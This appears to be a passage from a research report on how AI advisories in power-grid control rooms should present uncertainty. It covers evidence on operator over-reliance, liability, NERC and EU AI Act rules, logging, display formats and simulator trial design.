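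Like any solver, the digital twin can't detect errors in its own inputs, such as wrong switch positions or a poor wind forecast. Operators may also think recommendations that have passed several filters are safer than they are, unless the screen shows what the simulations assumed.

Operators' final check of AI recommendations would be hardest during emergencies. Choi and colleagues estimate that operators in an event like the Texas winter storm of 2021 could receive more than 100,000 alarms a day (over one a second), compared with about 1,000 normally. They would need help urgently but have very little time to examine it.

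The results NREL published in 2024 concern a different task, matching equipment names in two models of the same grid. The language model did in minutes what usually takes staff weeks. A simulation that used the matched names closely followed one from the real control system. This suggests the tool could save engineers a lot of work, but the test involved no decisions by operators.

A slide by Kroposki in *Generative AI for Grid Operations* shows an imagined conversation in which eGridGPT warns an operator that demand will increase in two hours and adds "95% Probability". The operator can't tell whether this is the chance that demand will rise at all, the chance that it will rise enough to cause an emergency, or the model's confidence in its own answer. In June 2026, Choi mentioned no trial with operators, and said that one remaining obstacle was a shortage of training data, because confidentiality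 agreements protect the grid's data.

Tests of a similar assistant, GridMind, have also focused on the software. Argonne National Laboratory, which developed it, reports that it consistently gave correct results on standard grid models when run with several language models. Such testing is necessary before a trial with operators but can't replace one.

AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for critical infrastructure such as power grids and railways, has planned for tests with people from the start. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, the project's evaluation framework has 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios. The framework includes methods for measuring operators' trust and workload, and software that simulates cyberattacks and equipment failures.

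The project's assistant combines an operator interface with AI agents that learn by trial and error in a simulated grid (AI4REALNET, 2026). Enlit's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that the public version will include modules for quantifying uncertainty. If operators took part in the simulated failures, researchers could see whether people notice when a disturbance has made the AI's advice wrong.

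### What small studies can detect

Small studies are good at finding design faults. If a label would confuse 30% of operators, there is a 94% chance that it will confuse at least one in a group of eight, and a 76% chance in a group of four. One engineer was enough to reveal that ACAT used the wrong names for equipment.

Small studies are much worse at showing that a problem is rare. If eight operators each receive one wrong recommendation and all reject it, the true share of operators who would accept it could still be as high as 31%, at the 95% confidence level. With four operators, it could be 53%. The TenneT study included all eight of the tool's users, so it did not have to generalise to other people in that control room. But it covered only a few situations, and a bad plan on another day might be more convincing.

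In think-aloud sessions, people describe their thoughts as they use a tool, which can reveal what they notice and misunderstand. But most of the paper-mill operators fell silent and needed repeated prompting. Describing each step may also make people more careful than they would be on a busy shift. Wenskovitch and colleagues did not ask the engineer to think aloud, partly because it could have distorted the study's measurements of mental effort.

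Satisfaction scales measure whether people like a tool. On a scale from −2 to +2, the four paper-mill operators gave the prototype an average of 0.9 for usefulness and 1.0 for satisfaction, although one of them rated it negatively throughout. People can rate a worse design more highly, as they did in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on over-reliance.

People's ratings of their own performance are no better evidence. The engineer who tested ACAT gave himself the highest possible mark on every problem, but some of his solutions left parts of the grid outside their limits. In one case, he found a complete solution in the practice simulator, then left out a step on the main system because he was confident he didn't need it.

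Asking people whether they would rely on a tool doesn't show what they would do either. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a language-model assistant with an ordinary dashboard for industrial tasks, treats stated willingness to rely on a system as separate from actual reliance. It also gives three signs that people rely on a system too much:

- They accept its advice more often than it is right.
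- They accept wrong advice more often than right advice.
- They accept wrong advice on questions they would have got right alone more often than they accept right advice on questions they would have got wrong.

Comparing how often operators accept advice with how often the tool is right can miss serious over-reliance. Suppose a tool makes 20 recommendations, 16 of them right, and an operator accepts 12 of the right ones and all four wrong ones. The operator has accepted 80% of the advice, which matches the tool's accuracy, but that includes all of the wrong recommendations and only 75% of the right ones. Nobody can work out these separate rates for ACAT, GridOptions or the paper-mill prototype, because the researchers did not record which advice was wrong and whether people followed it.

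## What do rules and accountability ask of AI advice?

Rules generally leave people responsible for decisions they make with AI advice, but none of the main official documents prescribes a format for showing uncertainty. Few rules require utilities to keep the records needed to check whether operators follow the right advice. Being held responsible affects how operators use uncertain advice, because they may expect more blame for one kind of mistake than another.

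### Blame for following and for overriding

An operator who wrongly follows an AI system can say that the system recommended the action, but one who wrongly overrides it has visibly rejected good advice. If managers judge the override more harshly, operators have a reason to make defensive decisions, which are easier to justify but not necessarily better.

The best evidence comes from medicine. *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment* (Studdert et al., 2005) surveyed 824 specialist doctors in Pennsylvania, and 93% said they practised defensively, for example by ordering unnecessary tests. These doctors worked in fields with many lawsuits during an insurance crisis, so the figure is probably unusually high.

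Two experiments tested how people judge a doctor who used AI. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to assess a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, people judged the doctor more leniently for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, people were not similarly lenient toward a doctor who rejected it.

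In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) told mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% of the jurors sided with the patient if an AI system had spotted the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. When the AI had spotted the bleed, fewer jurors sided with the patient if they also learned how often the AI raised false alarms. Information about a tool's errors may therefore protect people who have good reasons to override it from liability.

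These experiments measured how the public judges doctors, not how managers judge operators or what operators do to avoid blame. No study appears to have measured whether operators in a grid control room use AI advice to protect themselves from blame. The nearest evidence comes from the paper mill, where several operators saw the AI system as a way to justify their decisions afterwards.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the operator cares only about blame, and wrongly overriding the AI brings three times as much blame as wrongly following it. If p is the chance that the advice is wrong, following it brings an average blame of p, and overriding it brings 3 × (1 − p). Overriding is the safer choice for the operator only when

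p > 3 × (1 − p), that is, when p > 75%.

This operator would follow advice that was 70% likely to be wrong. Real operators also care about preventing outages, so the calculation overstates the effect of blame. But a better confidence display can't fully correct a decision that depends on blame.

### North American standards and advice

North American grid companies already have binding duties that apply whatever tools they use. NERC's reliability standards require them to staff key control-room positions with certified operators and to train those operators. Transmission operators must act to keep their part of the grid reliable, so a company can't pass this duty to the supplier of an AI tool.

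One standard, TOP-010, comes close to a rule on communicating uncertainty. It requires transmission operators to have procedures for evaluating the quality of the data and analysis behind their real-time assessments of the grid, and for indicating that quality to the staff on shift. It would presumably cover an AI tool that produced part of such an assessment, though it isn't specifically about AI. Companies are free to indicate quality with a number, a word or a colour.

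Companies are not required to follow the advice in NERC's 2024 white paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Real-Time System Operations*. The paper has a chapter on human factors and cites the growing mental demands on operators as one reason for AI support. It also includes a survey of the industry, but a survey of companies can't show how well their operators distinguish right AI advice from wrong AI advice. That would require records of individual decisions.

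In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners including agencies from Australia, Britain and Germany published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment. The guidance recommends keeping people involved in decisions, preserving their ability to work without AI, and designing systems that fail safely. It also advises that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions for such equipment. The principles aren't binding, and they don't specify how to present probabilities or confidence scores.

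### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has binding rules for "high-risk" systems, but the rules for critical infrastructure don't apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

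| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI, and general provisions |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, including critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI built into regulated products |

The EU AI Act's requirement on AI literacy, meaning staff's knowledge of AI and its risks, covers utilities that use AI. It has applied since February 2025 and remains in place, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The Act doesn't specify that staff must learn to read probabilities or practise with wrong AI advice.

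The Act's high-risk rules will cover AI intended as a "safety component" in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but not every AI tool in a control room. The preamble describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property, such as those that monitor water pressure. A tool that warns of dangerous pressure in a pipe would therefore probably count, but a demand forecast used for buying power probably would not. A tool that recommends ways to prevent an overload is harder to classify.

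The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) offer some help, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The law firm McCann FitzGerald calls the test for infrastructure "a narrow gateway" in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, because a system must meet several conditions at once. But the firm Cuatrecasas points out that under the draft a system can be high-risk even if a person is involved, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose. A supplier therefore can't avoid the rules just by leaving the final decision to an operator.

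For systems that do count as high-risk, four articles matter most for uncertain advice.

| Article | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 13, transparency | Instructions that state the system's accuracy, the metrics used and the known circumstances that could affect it | Whether each piece of advice must show its own uncertainty |
| 14, human oversight | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay aware of over-reliance and override its output | How often people must catch wrong advice |
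| 15, accuracy | An appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life | What level is appropriate, and whether confidence scores must be calibrated |
| 26, duties of users | Oversight by people with the necessary competence, training and authority | How much training, and how to test it |

The first three articles apply mainly to the company that supplies the system, and Article 26 to the utility that uses it. Together they give operators strong formal authority to reject advice, but they are much less specific about the information operators need to use that authority well.

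An overall accuracy figure in the instructions can be nearly useless for a particular decision. The line described earlier overloads on 5 of every 100 evenings, so a tool could reach 95% accuracy by always predicting "no overload". Even a good tool's overall accuracy doesn't show whether tonight's forecast is one of its less certain ones. Article 13 also requires, where applicable, information that helps users interpret a system's output. A supplier could meet this requirement with a probability, a range or a written explanation.

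Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act puts too much of the responsibility on suppliers and gives too little attention to the design and working conditions that cause the bias. The paper also questions whether making people aware of the bias is enough. The experiments by Li and colleagues give some reason for doubt, because people who learned that an AI's confidence was miscalibrated did not make better final decisions.

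Technical standards could fill some of these gaps. Suppliers that follow the EU's official standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one such standard, on quality management. The European Parliament reports that the rest are still in development. A later standard could require suppliers to test calibration or show uncertainty in a particular way, but the Act does not guarantee this.

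### What regulators are finding out

Regulators in the United States are still learning which AI tools utilities use. Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* that New York's regulators launched an audit of gas, water and electric utilities on 17 September. Utilities must explain how they use AI and whether each system is generative or uses older kinds of machine learning. The News International reported that the first filings were due in 60 days, which would be 16 November.

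The New York filings will be a useful inventory of tools. They could reveal, for instance, that several utilities depend on the same type of model. But an inventory doesn't show how often the tools are wrong or how operators respond when they are. The audit's launch is evidence that regulators are concerned about dependence on AI, but it doesn't establish that operators rely on it too much.

Arizona's inquiry is at an even earlier stage. According to the Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry* (2026), the state began examining in March how AI is used in the daily operation of energy and water systems. EEPower's *Arizona's AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need to Prove*, a trade commentary, advises utilities to list all their AI systems, including those inside suppliers' products. It also advises them to record every model update as carefully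 as a change to a protection relay, the device that disconnects faulty equipment.

The expert's remark to Wilden that few utilities could retrace an AI system's steps is one person's judgement, not the result of an audit or survey. An article in Utility Dive makes a similar claim about cybersecurity tools. It gives the hypothetical example of a system that reduces 10,000 daily events to 500 alerts, and argues that most utilities couldn't show why the AI had dismissed the other 9,500. To check software that hides grid alarms, a utility would likewise need records of why the software hid each one.

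### What a useful log contains

For each piece of advice, a utility needs a linked record of what the AI advised, how confident it was, what the operator did and what happened. It needs all four to check both whether the AI's confidence matched how often it was right and whether operators relied on its advice appropriately. It also needs details such as the model version to tell whether an old record applies to the tool now in use.

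| Missing from the log | What the utility can't find out |
|---|---|
| The exact advice, including the event and period | Whether the advice was right |
| The stated confidence | Whether the tool is calibrated |
| The operator's response and its time | Whether the operator followed wrong advice or caught it |
| The outcome | Whether the advice or the override was right |
| The versions of the model and input data | Whether past results apply to the present tool |
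| What the screen showed | Whether the operator could have seen the uncertainty |

The outcome is the hardest item to record because, when a precaution works, nobody sees what would have happened without it. In the earlier example, the forecast gives a 40% chance of overload on each of ten evenings, four of which would bring an overload if nobody acted. If an operator redispatches on all ten and prevents the overloads, a simple log will show ten warnings at 40% and no events, as if the tool had badly overestimated the risk. If engineers then lowered the forecast to nearly zero, operators would stop redispatching, and overloads would occur on four evenings in ten.

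Engineers can often avoid this mistake by simulating each evening with the actual wind and demand but without the redispatch. The log therefore has to include the state of the grid before the operator acted. The simulation still depends on a good model of the grid, so the utility should record whether an outcome was observed or simulated.

For written answers, the log should include the question, the documents the AI retrieved, any simulations it ran and the full reply. These records show what the system read and did, but they don't fully show why it gave its answer, because a language model's explanation may not reflect how it reached that answer. Keeping the inputs and model version at least lets engineers rerun the question and test whether a different document would have changed the reply.

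The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, but it doesn't list confidence scores or operators' responses among the required items for critical infrastructure. Utilities will generally have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That is far too short to test calibration on rare events, since a tool that gives four emergency alerts a year would produce only about two in that time. A utility that wants to test calibration will have to record more than the Act requires and keep the records for years.

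Logging decisions can also change them. Operators who expect managers to use every override against them may follow advice they doubt, or enter whatever reason is easiest to defend. This is conjecture for AI advice, but it is a good reason to separate reviews of the tool from disciplinary reviews.

The same log can protect an operator from outcome bias. If a line overloads after the operator decided to wait, the log can show that the advisory gave a 4% chance of overload, below the 10% threshold for redispatch.

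## What should an AI advisory look like for a given decision?

Rules leave utilities free to choose how an AI advisory shows uncertainty. The best format depends mostly on how long the operator has to decide and how much the forecast could still change. A set of 20 scenarios can help an operator plan for tomorrow but hinder one responding to an emergency.

### Three timeframes

In two sessions at a TenneT control room, Koster and colleagues had senior and regional operators think aloud as they worked. The researchers concluded that between a day ahead and real time, forecasts become more certain but operators have less time to act. They therefore designed a different way of working with AI for each timeframe.

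| Timeframe | Uncertainty | Time pressure | What the operator and the AI produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real time | Low | High | One plan to carry out now |
| Within the day | Medium | Medium | Staggered plans, with further actions ready if congestion gets worse |
| A day ahead | High | Low | Families of plans for diverging forecasts |

In real time, the AI reports that a piece of equipment has failed and that the grid is outside its safety limits. The operator restricts the search for a remedy to one region and less than five minutes of computing. The AI returns a few options, and the operator chooses one that would keep the grid safe even if something else failed.

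Within the day, the operator starts from a plan that removes most of the congestion. The operator locks in part of that plan, such as the layout of one substation, and asks the AI to search again for a sequence of actions that would remove the remaining congestion, to be taken as needed. The AI rechecks these actions against each new forecast and alerts the operator if they are no longer enough.

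A day ahead, the AI might show four forecasts that all predict congestion, but in different places. The operator picks two that differ, gets plans for each, and has the AI test each set of plans against the other forecast. If one combination of plans works for both forecasts, the operator can keep it ready and wait for better forecasts.

Nobody has yet tested whether these design patterns improve decisions. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025) reports that a control-room researcher and the tool's lead engineer reviewed the resulting interface, but no operators did. *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids* (Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues) presents a similar prototype in which operators guide the search step by step.

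Uncertainty can also be high in real time. Koster saw the load on one line climb to 110% of its limit although the forecast showed no congestion. When it reached 120%, the operator tested two ways of rerouting power, but neither was enough. The operator then isolated part of the grid, which relieved the line but left less backup, and ordered redispatch as a lasting remedy. The cause was a producer that had declared 0 MW but was generating 70 MW. An AI forecast based on the same declaration would probably have missed the overload too, however well it displayed its uncertainty.

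### One forecast in five forms

The earlier redispatch example shows how much the format matters. A line has a 15% chance of overloading this evening, and redispatch is worthwhile above 10%. An advisory could present this in at least five ways.

| Form | What the operator reads | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Bare recommendation | "Order redispatch for this evening." | Obeying or ignoring it without knowing how strong the case is |
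| Likelihood word | "An overload is unlikely this evening." | Waiting, because "unlikely" sounds safe |
| Probability | "15% chance that this line exceeds its limit at least once between 17:00 and 23:00." | Treating 15% as too small to matter |
| Range with scenarios | "Peak load 17:00–23:00: 84–104% of the limit (90% range). Above the limit in 3 of 20 scenarios." | Preparing only for the middle of the range, or for one scenario |
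| Probability and threshold | "15% chance that this line exceeds its limit at least once between 17:00 and 23:00. Redispatch is worthwhile above 10%." | Trusting a threshold that doesn't fit the costs |

The bare recommendation is the quickest to read, and here it is correct. But the operator can't tell from it whether the chance of an overload is 15% or 80%, or whether the designer assumed the right costs. There is moderate evidence against this form. LeClerc's students and the engineer who tested ACAT soon gave up on such advice, though the engineer had good reasons.

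The likelihood word is the worst choice for this decision, because "unlikely" suggests waiting when the operator should act. There is also strong evidence that people interpret such words differently. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people rated hedged AI messages as less likely to be correct (56 out of 100) than two unhedged versions (67 and 78). But an operator can't use a hedge to judge whether a probability is above a 10% threshold.

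A plain probability has the best evidence in its favour, though nearly all of that evidence comes from students and the public. Its main weakness is that people often don't know how high a probability has to be before they should act.

The range contains the most information, but people often misread it. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) showed staffing forecasts to 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom planned shifts. A shaded band marked the 95% prediction interval, and a button opened an explanation that a wider band meant more uncertainty. Participants had to name the days when care demand was least uncertain and the days when staff absences were most uncertain. They averaged only 0.38 on the first task and 0.31 on the second, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed days and wrong ones.

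The bands also lowered participants' confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. Lower confidence can be appropriate when a forecast is uncertain, but many of these participants had misunderstood how uncertain it was. The evidence that people misread ranges is strong, but the evidence on how ranges affect decisions is mixed, because they helped somewhat in the road-salting and wind-power games.

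The last form makes the comparison for the operator, but wrong cost figures can make its advice wrong. If an overload would cost less than about 133,000 euros instead of 200,000, the threshold would rise above 15% and the operator should wait. The evidence for this form is indirect. Students did better with a recommendation and a probability than with neither, but no study appears to have tested whether operators decide better when they see the threshold.

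For a redispatch decision with an hour or more to spare, the probability with its threshold is probably the best choice. The same advisory should look different earlier and later:

- **A day ahead:** "Overload in 3 of 20 scenarios, all with wind dropping before 18:00. Next forecast at 06:00."
- **Within the day:** "15% chance that this line exceeds its limit at least once between 17:00 and 23:00. Redispatch is worthwhile above 10%. Order by 15:00."
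- **Real time:** "Line at 104% of its limit. Opening coupler B would reduce this to 88%."

The deadline matters because redispatch requires long exchanges with power producers. During the unexpected overload that Koster saw, the operator judged redispatch too slow to be the immediate remedy.

### Optional parts

At TenneT, operators had to compare weather, electricity prices and maintenance schedules to work out why congestion occurred. An advisory that gave a reason, such as "Wind farm A drops by 300 MW at 18:00", would save them some of this work and give them something to check.

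Giving reasons for advice can also draw attention away from the evidence. When Rollwagen and colleagues added one-line reasons to proposed changes in a shift plan, participants spent 24% of their viewing time on the advice, up from 19%, and 65% on the plan itself, down from 73%. They accepted about 4.5 of six proposals with or without the reasons.

Signs of agreement can persuade people even when they don't indicate accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that assessed both photographs and technical specifications. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed. People who saw that the assessments agreed followed the AI more, but seeing a disagreement did not change people's decisions. Written explanations improved accuracy, but apparently by making people follow the AI more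 often, which helps when the AI is usually right.

The message "Both models predict an overload" could affect an operator the same way whether or not both models use the same faulty wind forecast. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict and explaining what the conflict means for the system's reliability.

**Past accuracy.** As the paper-mill study concluded, a record of past forecasts should include only those made under similar conditions and show how many there were. Rollwagen and colleagues tested a simpler version that compared the previous month's forecasts with what happened. With this record, participants identified 75% of the days with the most uncertainty about absences, up from 44% without it. They identified 28% of the days with the least uncertainty about care demand, down from 41%, but this fall was not statistically significant.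 Everyone used the version with the record last, so practice may explain the improvement.

**A warning of unfamiliar inputs.** Flehmig and colleagues recommend training operators to interpret uncertainty or, failing that, marking very uncertain estimates as potentially unreliable. They advise operators to respond to such estimates by triggering a safety barrier rather than waiting. That advice suits a hydrogen leak, where stopping is the safe choice. On a power grid, acting is not always safer than waiting, because switching a line or cutting off customers also carries risks.

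A grid operator needs to know what is unusual. During the overload at TenneT, "Plant B declared 0 MW and is producing 70 MW" would have been much more useful than "low confidence". Detecting this mismatch only requires comparing schedules with live measurements, which doesn't take advanced AI.

An advisory is more useful if it includes a second plan, as GridOptions does, because the first may be impossible, for example when a crew is working at the substation. For redispatch, the most useful alternative is often to wait, and the advisory can give the average cost of each choice, such as 20,000 euros for redispatch and 30,000 euros for waiting.

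An AI system can display **"No reliable estimate"** instead of a figure that is likely to be wrong, but people may take this as good news. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested 259 clinicians on choosing treatments for patients with acute breathing problems. In difficult cases, they made the right decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw wrong AI predictions.

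Hiding those predictions and displaying "the model defers to you" restored part of the lost accuracy. However, clinicians then missed needed treatments more often than they had without AI, even though they had confirmed beforehand that the message did not mean the patient was healthy. An operator could likewise take "no reliable estimate" to mean "probably no overload". Adding "the risk may be high" and a standard precaution might help, but this wording needs testing too.

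### The case for showing less

An advisory with all these parts would be hard to read quickly. At TenneT, each operator has six displays and a shared wall of screens. Koster observed that operators under pressure sometimes watch only the bars that show how heavily the lines are loaded. NESO reviewed tools that propose switching actions and found their interfaces underdeveloped for control rooms.

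A sensible compromise is to show the event, period, probability, threshold and deadline first, and to put reasons, past accuracy and other options one click away. Warnings about unfamiliar inputs and missing estimates should stay on the main display, because the operator needs them to judge whether to trust the probability.

People may also do well without seeing the uncertainty. The nurse-scheduling screen marked the days on which planners needed to change staffing. Participants identified those days almost perfectly, with scores of 0.94 to 0.96, but did badly when they had to interpret the uncertainty bands themselves.

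Software can go further and turn the probability into a safety margin before anyone sees it. Engineers call this a chance constraint, and *Risk-Aware Congestion Management with Capacity Limitation Contracts and Redispatch* (2025) cites studies that apply it to congestion. Suppose the forecast for the line's peak load is 94% of its limit and errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. To keep the chance of an overload below 10%, the forecast load must stay below

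100% − 1.28 × 6% ≈ 92%.

The operator sees a forecast of 94% against tonight's limit of 92% and knows to act. On a calm evening, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the limit would be about 97% and the same forecast would need no action. The operator can keep using the familiar load bars.

Operators already work with a margin of this kind. Grid companies generally require the system to survive the loss of any one component. According to Koster, this typically leaves only about half of the physical capacity usable. Operators sometimes let the load reach 120% of this reduced limit for a while, knowingly accepting some risk.

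Operators could not judge the risk of exceeding a limit if its uncertainty margin were hidden. Going 5 points over the limit would raise the chance of an overload to about 33% on the uncertain evening and 89% on the calm one. A display that hides the probability should therefore show it when an operator considers going over the limit.

The most extreme way to show operators less is to automate the decision. In early 2025 the Swiss grid company Swissgrid turned a tool that had advised operators on activating balancing power into a fully automated "autopilot". Swissgrid's stated goal was the highest possible usage rate, which doesn't measure how often the tool is right. Automation makes most sense for frequent, routine decisions whose results are soon clear.

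### A simulator trial

The TenneT evaluation included no poor AI advice. A better trial would split working operators into two groups in a control-room simulator and give both groups the same forecasts in different forms, such as the bare recommendation and the probability with its threshold. Testing all five forms at once would require many more operators.

The researchers would insert AI errors with causes that occur in practice, such as an outdated network model, a power plant that deviates from its schedule or a storm unlike the training data. Errors should be about as common as in real use. Some shifts should be quiet and others include alarm floods, because a format that helps with planning may fail in an emergency.

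The researchers must also define wrong advice without relying on the outcome. In a simulator, they can do this by setting the true probability themselves. If the screen shows a 4% chance of an overload when the true chance is 30%, an operator who waits because of the 4% figure has followed wrong advice, even if the line doesn't overload.

The trial should count separately how often operators follow wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people followed more wrong advice when their trust was high and rejected more right advice when it was low. A format that only raises trust would therefore lead operators to reject less right advice but follow more wrong advice.

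Operators' behaviour will also change as they get used to the tool. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They propose trials in which some people always have the tool, some never do, and others start or stop using it at different times. With five periods, this design has ten schedules and so needs at least ten people.

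Comparing new users with experienced ones shows whether any benefit from the tool fades, perhaps because people come to trust it too much or start ignoring its alerts. Comparing people who have lost the tool with people who never had it shows whether using it weakened their skills. The tool should keep running in the background when operators don't have access to it, so that researchers know what it would have advised.

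### Why rare errors make trials long

Suppose operators follow 40% of wrong advice with one format and 25% with another. The usual formula for the number of wrong advisories needed per format is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Here n is about 150, so the trial needs 300 wrong advisories in total. The length of the trial then depends on how often the AI is wrong.

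| Share of advisories that are wrong | Advisories needed | Shifts, at 20 advisories each |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,200 | 60 |
| 5% | 6,000 | 300 |
| 1% | 30,000 | 1,500 |

It takes far fewer shifts to detect a change in how often operators reject correct advice than in how often they follow wrong advice. If 5% of advisories are wrong, detecting a rise in rejections from 10% to 15% takes about 36 shifts per format, compared with 150 for the difference in how often operators follow wrong advice. A short trial could therefore show that a persuasive format reduces rejections of correct advice but miss that it also leads operators to follow more wrong advice.

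Even these numbers are too low, because they treat every decision as independent. One operator may be habitually trusting and another habitually skeptical. Suppose each operator uses one format for 15 shifts and sees one wrong advisory per shift. If the correlation between an operator's decisions is 0.1, the required number of wrong advisories rises by a factor of

1 + (15 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.4.

The trial would then need 48 operators and 720 shifts. That is six times as many operators as used GridOptions at TenneT, so several companies would have to take part. With ten operators per format and the same correlation, no number of shifts would provide as much information as 150 independent decisions, so longer trials can't fully replace more people. Having every operator use both formats would reduce the number of operators needed, but habits from the first format could affect how they use the second.

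Researchers could shorten the trial by making the AI wrong more often, but operators would probably notice and become more careful, as the speed-dating experiment suggests. One compromise is to keep errors at a realistic rate for several weeks and then plant several in the last few shifts. The first of these planted errors would be the most informative, because operators would not yet expect them.
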